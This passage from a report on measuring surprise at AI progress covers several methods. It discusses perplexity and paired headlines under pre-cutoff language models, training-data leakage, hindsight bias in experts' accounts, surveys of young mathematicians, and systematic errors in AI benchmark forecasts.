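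Novelty can also fall because outlets publish more articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the outlets it covers published an average of 132 articles about AI a month before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month afterwards. A window of seven articles would have covered about a day and a half before the release and about six hours after it. Articles published within hours of each other often cover the same story, so novelty would fall even if journalists covered as wide a range of subjects as before. Measuring the window in days avoids this. Some outlets barely covered AI before the release (only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the data date from before it), so a researcher should follow outlets that covered AI throughout.

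*Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023) measures the novelty and resonance of AI research papers. It compares each paper with those from the previous 12 months, which can show how a field's subjects change but not how the public reacts.

A more basic limitation of topic mixes for measuring surprise is that they ignore word order. "AI wins gold" and "AI fails to win gold" are about the same topics, so their novelty scores would be nearly identical, even though the first reports a milestone reached early and the second a disappointment.

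### Perplexity

Language models do take word order into account. A model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each token based on the ones before it. If its training text all dates from before an event, a researcher can use it to calculate the average surprisal of what people wrote afterwards:

A = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The text has n tokens, and xᵢ is the ith. Perplexity is 2ᴬ, where A is the average surprisal in bits per token. A text with a perplexity of 8 has an average surprisal of 3 bits, as if each token had been picked from eight equally likely options. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) uses average surprisal instead of topic mixes to calculate the novelty, transience and resonance of each turn in a conversation.

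Wang (2024), in *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and gave it a passage on quantum physics that ended just before "low temperature" or "room temperature". Physicists usually observe the effect in question at low temperatures, and observing it at room temperature would be a remarkable advance. The model gave "low" a probability of 17% (a surprisal of 2.58 bits) and "room" 5% (4.42 bits), so the more novel claim scored higher, as it should. But the difference of 1.84 bits would raise the average over a 500-token passage by less than 0.004 bits, so the average for a whole article can hide an important new claim that depends on one word.

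The largest test of perplexity as a measure of surprise is by Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*. They calculated the perplexity of the abstracts of more than two million research papers under five open language models, using only papers published after each model's training data ended. They then looked up 33 papers from three year-end lists of notable science in 2024. These are the average perplexities under one of the models, Llama 3, with the equivalent number of bits per token:

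| Papers | Average perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original research articles | 9.15 | 3.2 |
| *Nature*'s 10 | 12.25 | 3.6 |
| *Physics World*'s Top 10 Breakthroughs | 11.02 | 3.5 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' Fascinating Findings | 12.19 | 3.6 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 | 3.6 |

The listed papers had significantly higher perplexity under every model tested. Papers that a panel of 11 scientists had nominated as surprising also had significantly higher perplexity under every model than those the panel had nominated as unsurprising. High-perplexity papers also went more often to both the most and the least prestigious journals, and their reviewers used more words such as "perhaps" and "maybe".

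Perplexity is still a poor way to find a breakthrough. The average perplexity of the *Nature* papers was in the top 18% of all papers, so more than 300,000 others scored higher. Retracted papers scored about as high as the celebrated ones. In the arts and humanities, the pattern reversed, and the most perplexing papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals and get fewer citations.

Wording may explain part of the gap. Zhang and Evans replaced up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms, and the perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation. They took this as evidence that perplexity mostly reflects meaning. But their test statistics imply that, under the model with the weakest result, the listed papers were only about 0.6 standard deviations above the rest. Replacing a few words with synonyms could therefore change an abstract's perplexity by nearly as much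 as the gap between the listed papers and the rest. Scientists who know they have found something remarkable may also write about it differently, and "unprecedented" is one of the words that distinguish high-perplexity papers.

### Strange words and unexpected events

A language model assigns probabilities to sentences rather than events, so an expected event can seem surprising if the text describing it is unusual. Wang scored 80 papers from a yearly computing contest, and eight had high surprisal although experts hadn't judged them novel. Two of the eight were full of formulas, one addressed the reader as "you", and three came from a single team that reported small improvements to one method in its own consistent style.

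New names cause the same problem. A model trained only on text from before November 2022 was trained on no examples of the name "ChatGPT", so the first mention in any article will probably raise the surprisal, even if the article is about a school's homework policy. Ordinary rare words have a similar effect. In *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of 225 Spanish nouns, surprisal was higher for less frequent nouns under all the models. Surprisal also seemed to predict when children learn a noun, but it added nothing once the researchers controlled for frequency and length.

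Unexpected events can also be described in ordinary text. The headline "AI wins gold at maths contest" uses only common words, and journalists and forecasters may have written about such a victory for years before it happened. That earlier writing would make the headline more probable without making anyone expect the victory sooner. Zhang and Evans make a related point that a scientific paper with a breakthrough method or dataset may not read strangely.

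### Paired headlines

Comparing two versions of the same sentence removes most of the effect of style. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes this approach, in which a researcher measures the surprisal of alternative endings to the same text. A researcher could compare the surprisal of "AI wins gold" and "AI fails to win gold" using a language model whose training text ends before the contest.

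No published study seems to have tested paired headlines from AI news as a measure of surprise at AI. Researchers have already collected suitable articles, such as the worldwide set from 2018 to November 2023 in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), but used them to study sentiment and topics.

The closest precedent is BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each test item pairs a real neuroscience abstract with a version whose main result was changed. A model is correct if it gives the real abstract the lower perplexity, and models scored this way did better than human experts.

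The headlines have to be the same length. "AI fails to win gold" has two more words than "AI wins gold", and each extra word adds to the total surprisal. Averaging per word doesn't solve this, because "to" is almost certain after "fails" and would pull the average down. "AI misses gold" is a better match. Then the researcher calculates

G = S("AI wins gold") − S("AI misses gold")

where S is the total surprisal of a headline. Suppose the first headline has 31 bits and the second 33. G is then −2, so the model considers the victory headline four times as probable. But newspapers report victories far more often than near misses, so this could be true even if everyone expected a miss.

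A researcher can estimate that habit from comparison events. Suppose that, for 20 other contests in which forecasters had given even odds, the "wins" headline was on average 5 bits less surprising than the "misses" headline. The AI victory is then −2 − (−5), or 3 bits, more surprising than an even bet, which corresponds to odds of one to eight, or a probability of about 11%. Before trusting the figure, the researcher should check, on a few hundred resolved forecasting questions, that the method gives low probabilities where forecasters did.

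Pairing also cancels the surprisal of most new names, because words before the point where the headlines differ have the same surprisal in both. "GPT-5.5 wins gold" and "GPT-5.5 misses gold" therefore give a fair comparison even if "GPT-5.5" never appeared in the model's training data. A name after the verb might not cancel, because its probability can depend on the verb. Real articles don't come in matched pairs, so a researcher would need to replace product names with a phrase such as "the new system" and compare the AI articles with others from the same outlets and week. For constructed headlines, averaging over several paraphrases of each reduces the effect of quirks in wording. Wang used 20 paraphrases of each sentence.

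A model that predicts outcomes well may still be a poor guide to what people expected. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models trained on scientific text written backwards, which is not how people read. On BrainBench, a small one matched human experts and a larger one beat them. If a model is better than the public at predicting results, its surprisal will understate the public's surprise. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that larger models don't necessarily predict human reading times better, and that different models can give very different surprisal estimates. However, the five models that Zhang and Evans used ranked whole abstracts in nearly the same order, so disagreement between models may matter more for a short headline.

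### When later text gets into the training data

These measurements depend on the model having seen no text from after the event. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931 and measured its surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of the rise may come from new vocabulary, but the result shows that a training cut-off can produce a measurable change in surprisal.

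The cut-off wasn't perfect, though. The model had some information about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier version clearly had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Levine and colleagues explain that later facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. Later AI news could similarly get in through a 2024 web page whose list of related stories updates automatically. Training a model to hold conversations can also add modern habits. The team used a current AI model to judge talkie's answers, and one version began to answer in listicles. A researcher measuring surprise should therefore use the model from before this training.

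Leaked text makes events look more expected than they were. If a model would have given an outcome a 10% chance without the leak, and the leak raises that to 60%, the surprisal falls from 3.3 bits to 0.7. Famous events appear on more web pages than obscure ones, so they are more likely to leak. The measure would therefore tend to understate the biggest surprises most.

Adding dated text to an existing model doesn't solve the problem. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained a model on American English from 1990 to 2019, with every text marked with its year. They had too little text to train a model from scratch, so they started with one that other researchers had trained on undated text. The resulting model filled the gap in "President ___ made a speech today" with "Obama" for every year.

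They corrected this by giving the four most likely names equal starting probabilities, then adjusting them according to how well the completed sentence fitted each year. The model then named the right president for each period. Because its training text covered all those years, the method can show when a phrase became normal, but measuring how unlikely an event seemed the day before would require a model trained only on text from before the event.

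Researchers can test for leaks with results that nobody could have predicted, such as sports games between evenly matched teams played after the cut-off date. For each game, they can compare the probabilities the model gives to headlines announcing each team's win. A model without leaks should give the real winner's headline the higher probability about half the time. If it does so in 70% of several hundred games, its training data probably includes later text.

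## What experts say about their own surprise

Experts nearly always describe their surprise at an AI result after they know about it, and by then the knowledge has changed what they remember expecting. Language models have the same problem when later text leaks into their training data and makes past events look expected, but researchers can retrain a model using only earlier text.

### Remembering an expectation

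The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect, hindsight bias, in the 1970s. He gave students a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Before they answered, he told some of them which ending was supposedly the true one. They rated that ending as more likely than students who had been told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Different groups were told different endings, so the passage alone can't explain the higher ratings.

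Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested memory directly. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months afterwards, they asked the same students to recall their answers. Most overestimated the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

A researcher who gave an AI milestone a 5% chance but later remembers giving it 15% could honestly say she had always thought it possible, and she would calculate a surprisal of 2.7 bits instead of 4.3.

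Some people go further and forget that they ever had doubts. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), parodied them a week after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution. Its imaginary sceptic insists that "no one ever denied" AI could do such a thing, and Aaronson adds in brackets that the sceptic did deny it. The parody names nobody, so it can't show how common this is. Aaronson also relies on memory when he says that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that a solved Millennium problem was a reason to panic.

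Publicity has the opposite effect and can exaggerate surprise. "I was seriously wrong" makes a better headline than "about what I expected", and writers who want readers to grasp the size of an event have a reason to use stronger language. Aaronson began *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) by explaining that his earlier posts and their titles hadn't done justice to what was happening. There is no reason to doubt that he was astonished, but the title may partly reflect his frustration with the earlier ones, so it is an imperfect measure of his astonishment. The two distortions can't be relied on to cancel out, because hindsight bias changes the probabilities people remember, while publicity affects who speaks and how strongly.

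### Turning remarks into data

Researchers can still learn from such remarks by recording the same facts about each one: the speaker, the date, the event, whether AI did more or less than the speaker expected, and whether the speaker had already recorded a forecast. The last fact matters most. A remark about a recorded forecast that proved wrong is a documented miss, like Todd's account of the forecasts he had filed with the expert panel. If the speaker only remembers an earlier expectation, the remark is a claimed update, and if the speaker mentions no expectation, it is general amazement.

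The event has to be described precisely, because experts are often surprised by one part of a result and not by another. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can't have a certain kind of large advantage over ordinary ones. When an AI system proved the conjecture, Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, joked that people should listen to him more. He had been right about the mathematics, but the conjecture did not include a forecast of when a machine would prove it.

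Duplicate stories also have to be removed. Croxton's story ran on both Nextgov/FCW and Defense One, so a careless search would count one admission of error twice. Because the categories leave room for judgement, two people should code the remarks separately and report how often they agree.

Collected statements will overstate experts' surprise if surprised experts are more likely to comment than others. Suppose a result surprises 30 of 100 experts. If half of the surprised experts write about it and only one in 14 of the others do, a collector will find 15 surprised experts and five unsurprised ones, and will report that 75% were surprised when the true figure is 30%. The collector can avoid this by listing the experts before the event, for example everyone on a conference committee, then looking up what each of them said and counting silence as a separate answer.

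People who say they weren't surprised need checking as well. In a comment on Aaronson's (2026) *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, someone signing as "Fan of the Blog" was "not surprised in the least" by the proof. The commenter pointed to confident past messages on the same blog and a one-penny bet with another reader. Anyone can look those up, which makes this better evidence than most professors' recollections. Aaronson's nine-year-old son wasn't surprised either, but he probably had no forecast to compare with the result. Aaronson suggested that only people who grew up when humans did the mathematics can be surprised by such things.

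### Experts in 2023 and 2026

In August 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then a grantmaker, and the journalist Kelsey Piper gathered researchers' impressions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had told an interviewer that he used to think anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He said the progress "completely caught me off guard". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate committee that he "and many others" had been surprised. Cotra had heard similar things in private from many academics, some of whom were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even after using the free version of ChatGPT.

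These impressions agree with the forecasting contests, but they add less evidence than the number of people involved suggests. Bengio's remark about "many others" counts as only one person's account. The private conversations have no names, dates or earlier forecasts, and nobody knows how many researchers told Cotra that they had expected the progress. Academics talking to a grantmaker who worries about fast AI progress may also stress what they expect to interest her. Jacob Steinhardt's surprise at the MATH results is better documented, because he wrote down his doubts in 2021.

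Croxton's story from November 2026 reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Neither year has arrived, so if a forecaster admits to being "seriously wrong" about such a date, a coder should record a revision, not a miss.

Mathematicians have supplied the richest material since the autumn of 2026. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls his forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In 2006 he thought someone would prove it by 2011, in 2016 that it would take until 2026, and in January 2026 that it would take another 10 to 20 years. The proof came about seven months later. He calls his last forecast "right literally but wrong really", because a proof in 2026 does fall before 2046. He offers no earlier text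 to check these recollections against.

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, could be coded as either surprised or unsurprised. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article on young mathematicians, he publicly estimated a month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved that humans and AI would settle it together in about 2050. But McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, writes that Tao "saw this coming" a month before, citing an interview in which he said that mathematics was entering an industrial era. Both accounts can be right, since Tao foresaw how mathematicians would work but misjudged the date of one theorem by about 24 years.

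Other remarks are too vague to score. In February 2026, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted the Fields medalist Martin Hairer as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. He gave no date and didn't define "safe", and he could still argue that the proofs since then have combined old ideas. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, called the proof perhaps "the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics" but didn't say when he had expected it.

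Here is how a coder might classify some of these statements:

| Speaker | Event | Earlier expectation | Recorded beforehand? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Language models | Hundreds of years away | Recalled in an interview | Claimed update |
| Bengio | ChatGPT | None given | No | General amazement |
| Todd | Best FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | Yes | Documented miss |
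| Gasarch | Unique Games Conjecture | 10 to 20 more years | Recalled in a blog post | Claimed update |
| Tao | Riemann hypothesis | About 2050 | Yes, a month before | Documented miss |
| Yates | Riemann hypothesis | None given | No | General amazement |
| "Fan of the Blog" | Riemann hypothesis | Soon | Cites old messages and a bet | Not surprised |

Six of the seven experts were surprised or should have been. That proportion is not meaningful because nobody chose the speakers in advance. The table is more useful for showing how few of the statements could be scored.

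### Aaronson and Fortnow

Two complexity theorists who followed the same results in late 2026 came to different conclusions about how soon anyone will prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Both men believe that P ≠ NP.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The next day OpenAI proved that the time a computer needs to multiply two large tables of numbers grows as their size raised to a power, and that the lowest possible power is 9/4. Aaronson felt vindicated, because he had long doubted colleagues who were sure it was 2. But he was shocked that AI could prove any limit above 2, since he had never expected that to be much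 easier than proving P ≠ NP. He now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever", that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

Lance Fortnow, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Gasarch, gave his opinion there on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He has long believed that he won't see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine", and he wrote that AI hadn't changed his mind. Such a proof must show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he thinks researchers understand computation too poorly even to have a good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the Moon. His post mentions the Riemann proof but none of the results that had moved Aaronson.

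The main question is how much a proven limit on one kind of computation reveals about P ≠ NP. Suppose two people both start with a 5% chance of a proof within five years. One thinks the matrix result was eight times as likely if AI is close to proving P ≠ NP as it would be otherwise, so her probability should rise to about 30%. The other thinks the result was equally likely either way, so his should stay at 5%. Both have responded correctly given what they believe about the result, even though only her surprise changes the forecast.

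One of Fortnow's readers challenged his confidence on different grounds, arguing that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, so ruling out a proof by AI amounts to ruling out a proof by humans over several centuries. Fortnow's comparison with cavemen suggests a possible answer, which is that extra labour doesn't help when the ideas are missing. The disagreement then depends on whether AI systems will supply new ideas as well as labour, which the two men's remarks can't settle.

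Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow gave a probability. "Not far" has no deadline, so events could never clearly refute Aaronson, and Fortnow's "in my lifetime" could be settled early only if he is wrong. If each stated his chance of a proof by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040, readers could eventually tell which of them had interpreted November 2026 correctly. Until then, an article could make the field look shocked by quoting only Aaronson, or calm by quoting only Fortnow.

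Aaronson's post also shows how quickly an expert's standards change. A researcher working with AI had just proved a result about quantum computers that would have been among the best in complexity theory in 2025, yet Aaronson had to remind himself that it had happened.

### What young mathematicians reported

In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department, published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. According to DeepTech, they had planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered anonymously.

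The best-known question was whether the probability of staying in academic mathematics after the PhD or postdoc had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months". Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen. He also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 76% expected more difficulty getting a permanent post.

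The question records only the direction of a change, not its size. A student whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as one whose chance fell from 80% to 10%. Headlines ignored this distinction. DeepTech's headline said that 70% of graduate students were thinking of quitting, and Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) similarly overstated the result.

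The answers also mix surprise at AI with worries about jobs. DeepTech quoted a respondent who compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoc costs a university with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. Someone who makes that calculation may be less surprised by what AI can prove than by how universities might respond. A student who concluded in 2024 that AI would soon prove theorems would have lowered her estimate of her chances then, and would report no change in 2026. She would be in the remaining fifth or so of respondents, along with students who think AI won't affect them at all.

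Hindsight bias applies here too, because respondents had to remember how they had felt two months earlier. People who are gloomy in September may think they were already gloomy in July, and so understate how much their mood fell. The survey also missed the biggest shocks of the autumn, because almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October, and all of them came in before the Riemann proof.

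The greatest uncertainty is who answered. The questionnaire spread among friends and colleagues, so the number of people who received it is unknown, and students who are upset about AI had more reason to fill it in and forward it. If 1,000 people had seen the link, the 188 or so who reported a fall would show only that the true share of them was between 19% and 92%. The results also don't cover professors with permanent posts, who have less to lose.

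The Bristol mathematician Hagen (2026) opened *Informal questionnaire for researchers* on 24 October for mathematics researchers of every rank. Its questions cover their position in the profession and the economy, so readers can compare postdocs with professors. Hagen says it isn't a rigorous survey. Respondents answer in free text, so they can explain their reasons, but the answers are public, and a postdoc looking for a job might hesitate to write something they would put on an anonymous form.

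Either questionnaire could produce much better evidence if the organisers asked respondents for their chance of staying in mathematics as a number, and asked them again six months later, as the expert panel does. Respondents would then not have to remember their earlier answers.

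## What the pattern of errors says about forecasting bias

The mathematicians who wrote about their surprise in 2026 had mostly expected too little of AI, and so had most of the people in the forecasting contests. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters systematically underestimate AI or that readers should raise every AI forecast. Raising every forecast helps only if there is a bias, meaning errors that lean the same way across many questions. If forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low, raising them all makes about half of them worse.

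AI has mostly reached benchmark results earlier than forecast, by a wide margin in 2022 and 2026 and a narrow one in 2023 and 2025. Outside benchmarks, the record is mixed. AI companies' revenue was higher than forecast, and public worry about AI was lower. Most forecasters expected no large effect on growth or employment, and nobody has yet found one. Superforecasters and the public usually made larger errors than specialists did.

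Some good forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Ajeya Cotra entered AI Digest's survey in December 2024 and came third out of 421 entrants, according to Epoch AI. A year later she graded her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath but far too low on revenue, forecasting $17 billion when the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

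### Expecting the older, slower trend

Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier rate. His forecasts often landed halfway between the two trends, and he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so most of his forecasts were too low.

Cotra did something similar with METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) describes her reasoning. In January 2026, the record was just under five hours, and the horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that the recent pace was faster, so she forecast 24 hours.

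If the horizon doubled every four months, as the AI Futures Project came to believe, the same starting point would give about 46 hours. Measured in doublings, Cotra's 24-hour forecast was only about a third of the way from the slow trend to the fast one. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then decided her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

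Her forecast hadn't failed yet, since 12 hours is half of 24. The estimate was also very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

When two trends are equally likely, a median between them is a reasonable forecast, even though it will be too low if the faster trend holds. The forecast becomes biased if people still give the slow trend half the weight after the fast one has lasted for years.

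### Adding points to a score

Todd also blames his error on thinking about gains in percentage points instead of proportions. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster making this mistake expects a system at 10% to reach 12% in the same time. But the score has doubled, so a proportional forecast would be 20%.

Neither rule works over the whole range, because doubling takes a score of 60% past 100%. Log-odds solve this. Suppose each task has a difficulty d, and a system with ability θ solves it with probability p, where

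log₂( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = θ − d

If ability rises by the same amount every year, so do the log-odds. The score itself then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. A rise from 2% to 4% is about 1.03 bits in log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.30 bits. This is what the three rules predict for a system whose latest step was as large as the one from 2% to 4%:

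| Score now | Add 2 points | Double the score | Add 1.03 bits of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 20% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 52% | 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 92% | Impossible | 95% |

The choice of scale can greatly change a forecast extrapolated from past scores. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise for nine months gives about 67% by September 2026 in percentage points, but about 89% in log-odds. The actual score was 94%.

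At low scores, though, the method is sensitive to the starting value, because a small change in percentage points is a large change in log-odds. A forecaster who started in December 2024 from the 18.7% that Epoch AI measured for o3, instead of from 2%, would have extended a much flatter line and predicted about 61% for September 2026. The choice of starting value changed the forecast more than the choice between percentage points and log-odds did.

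Forecasters who extrapolate in log-odds also assume that a score can reach 100%, which it can't if some of the questions are faulty. On SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts of about 90% proved too high, Epoch AI cites analyses estimating that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty. Forecasters should check the assumption of a steady rise in log-odds against each benchmark's own history.

Combining many benchmarks is one way to get a steadier trend line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale, because any one benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and soon saturates. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress.

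### Doubting that test scores carry over

Todd also overestimated the gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new results. This doubt made forecasters badly wrong about mathematics, but it has held up better in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

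Cotra's forecasts for 2026 allow a comparison between fields. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She graded the forecasts in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably write a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether one could organise a child's birthday party. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks.

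Among the harder tasks, only a publishable mathematics paper was in dispute. AI agents had found proofs good enough for a journal, but several people doubted that the agents could explain them well enough. Cotra judged mathematics to be well ahead of her forecasts, games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

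A simple count suggests a smaller miss. Her probabilities imply that AI would manage five of the ten tasks by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). About 60% of the period had passed by mid-August, so if successes were spread evenly, AI would have managed three by then. It had managed three or four. The case for a large miss therefore depends on her judgement of how easily AI managed those tasks and how close it came to managing the others.

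Forecasters can also underestimate AI by focusing on the wrong route to an outcome. When AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", many respondents argued, according to Epoch AI, that a model was unlikely to devise a truly novel threat. They were probably right, but a model could also reach that rating if it could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

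### Guessing what companies will publish

Benchmark forecasters usually predict the best *published* score. Respondents who thought companies would hide high scores on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, were wrong. Anthropic ran 39 of the 40 tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%, and that score settled the question.

A company has reason to publish such a score if it wants to sell a model to security teams or claims to take danger seriously. Epoch AI thinks that an expectation that companies would hide risks may have lowered the forecasts for OpenAI's danger ratings, but only slightly. Respondents thought higher ratings for hacking and autonomy were more likely than not, even though a wish to hide risks would have applied to those ratings too.

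Secrecy can still make progress look slower than it is. The 2025 RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. The median forecast looked almost exactly right, but it may therefore have been too low.

### How one cause moves many questions

Every explanation so far assumes that there are many separate misses to explain, but a single advance can cause several of them. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

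nₑ = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of questions and ρ is the average correlation between the forecast errors on two questions. The effective number is how many independent questions would give an equally precise average. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

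Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 count as about 1.3 independent questions (4 ÷ 3.1). Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At 0.7, that limit is about 1.4.

If the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament had been unrelated, a calibrated group would have done as badly as the superforecasters at most a few times in a thousand. If the questions had a correlation of 0.7, a calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in 18, and as badly as the specialists about one time in five. The estimates for correlated questions come from converting each probability to a point on a normal curve and averaging the four. With that correlation, the superforecasters' result still looks poor but is not close to proof of miscalibration, and the specialists could easily have been unlucky.

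Nobody has measured the 0.7. The formula uses the correlation between forecast errors, which can differ from the correlation between scores. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. But if forecasters had predicted that common rise correctly, their remaining errors could be unrelated even though the scores were almost perfectly correlated.

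Dependence between questions also weakens evidence against a bias. Prieto found no overall bias, but his test could detect a gap of about 0.16 only if his 69 questions were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, they would carry about as much information as nine independent questions. The test could then detect only gaps of roughly 0.46 or more, so it could have missed a sizeable bias.

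Forecasters can also share errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that forecasting communities and AI companies have overlapping social networks and incentives. Four hundred people who read the same newsletter and extrapolate from the same graph provide closer to one independent forecast than to 400, so close agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

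### Which questions people ask

Organisers want forecasting questions that are important and uncertain, so they favour benchmarks with low but rising scores and rarely ask about ones that have been flat for years. They also favour benchmarks that AI companies care about. Companies optimise their models for SWE-bench Verified, for example, and some employees work on little else. Forecast errors on such questions are therefore poor evidence about the rest of AI.

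Selection continues after people have made their forecasts. Suppose forecasters give perfectly calibrated forecasts for 100 benchmarks, with 50 results above the median forecast and 50 below. Companies tend to announce scores that have improved, so a reviewer a year later might find published results for 45 of the benchmarks above the median and 25 of those below. She would report that 64% of the results had beaten the forecast, even though the forecasters had no bias. Questions that can settle early only if AI moves fast add to the impression that forecasters underestimate progress.

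The choice of tasks can also favour AI. Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. An Olympiad problem is short and has a definite answer, whereas planning a wedding involves many decisions that nobody writes down. A list of clearly worded questions will therefore contain more tasks like the Olympiad problem than ordinary work does, and forecasters who base their estimates on ordinary work will guess too low.

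### What the scores measure

A score can rise without any improvement in what AI can do. The commonest reason is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p

where p is its success rate on the others. With a fifth of the questions leaked and a true success rate of 60%, the score is 68%. A forecast of 62% is then six points too low by the rules of the question and two points too high as a statement about ability.

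Benchmark contamination is common. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in the MMLU benchmark 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The public learned this only when the company announced o3's score.

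But contamination can't explain the largest misses. The Olympiad's problems are new every year, and unsolved mathematical problems have no answers to leak. Forecasters gave AI the least chance of success in these areas.

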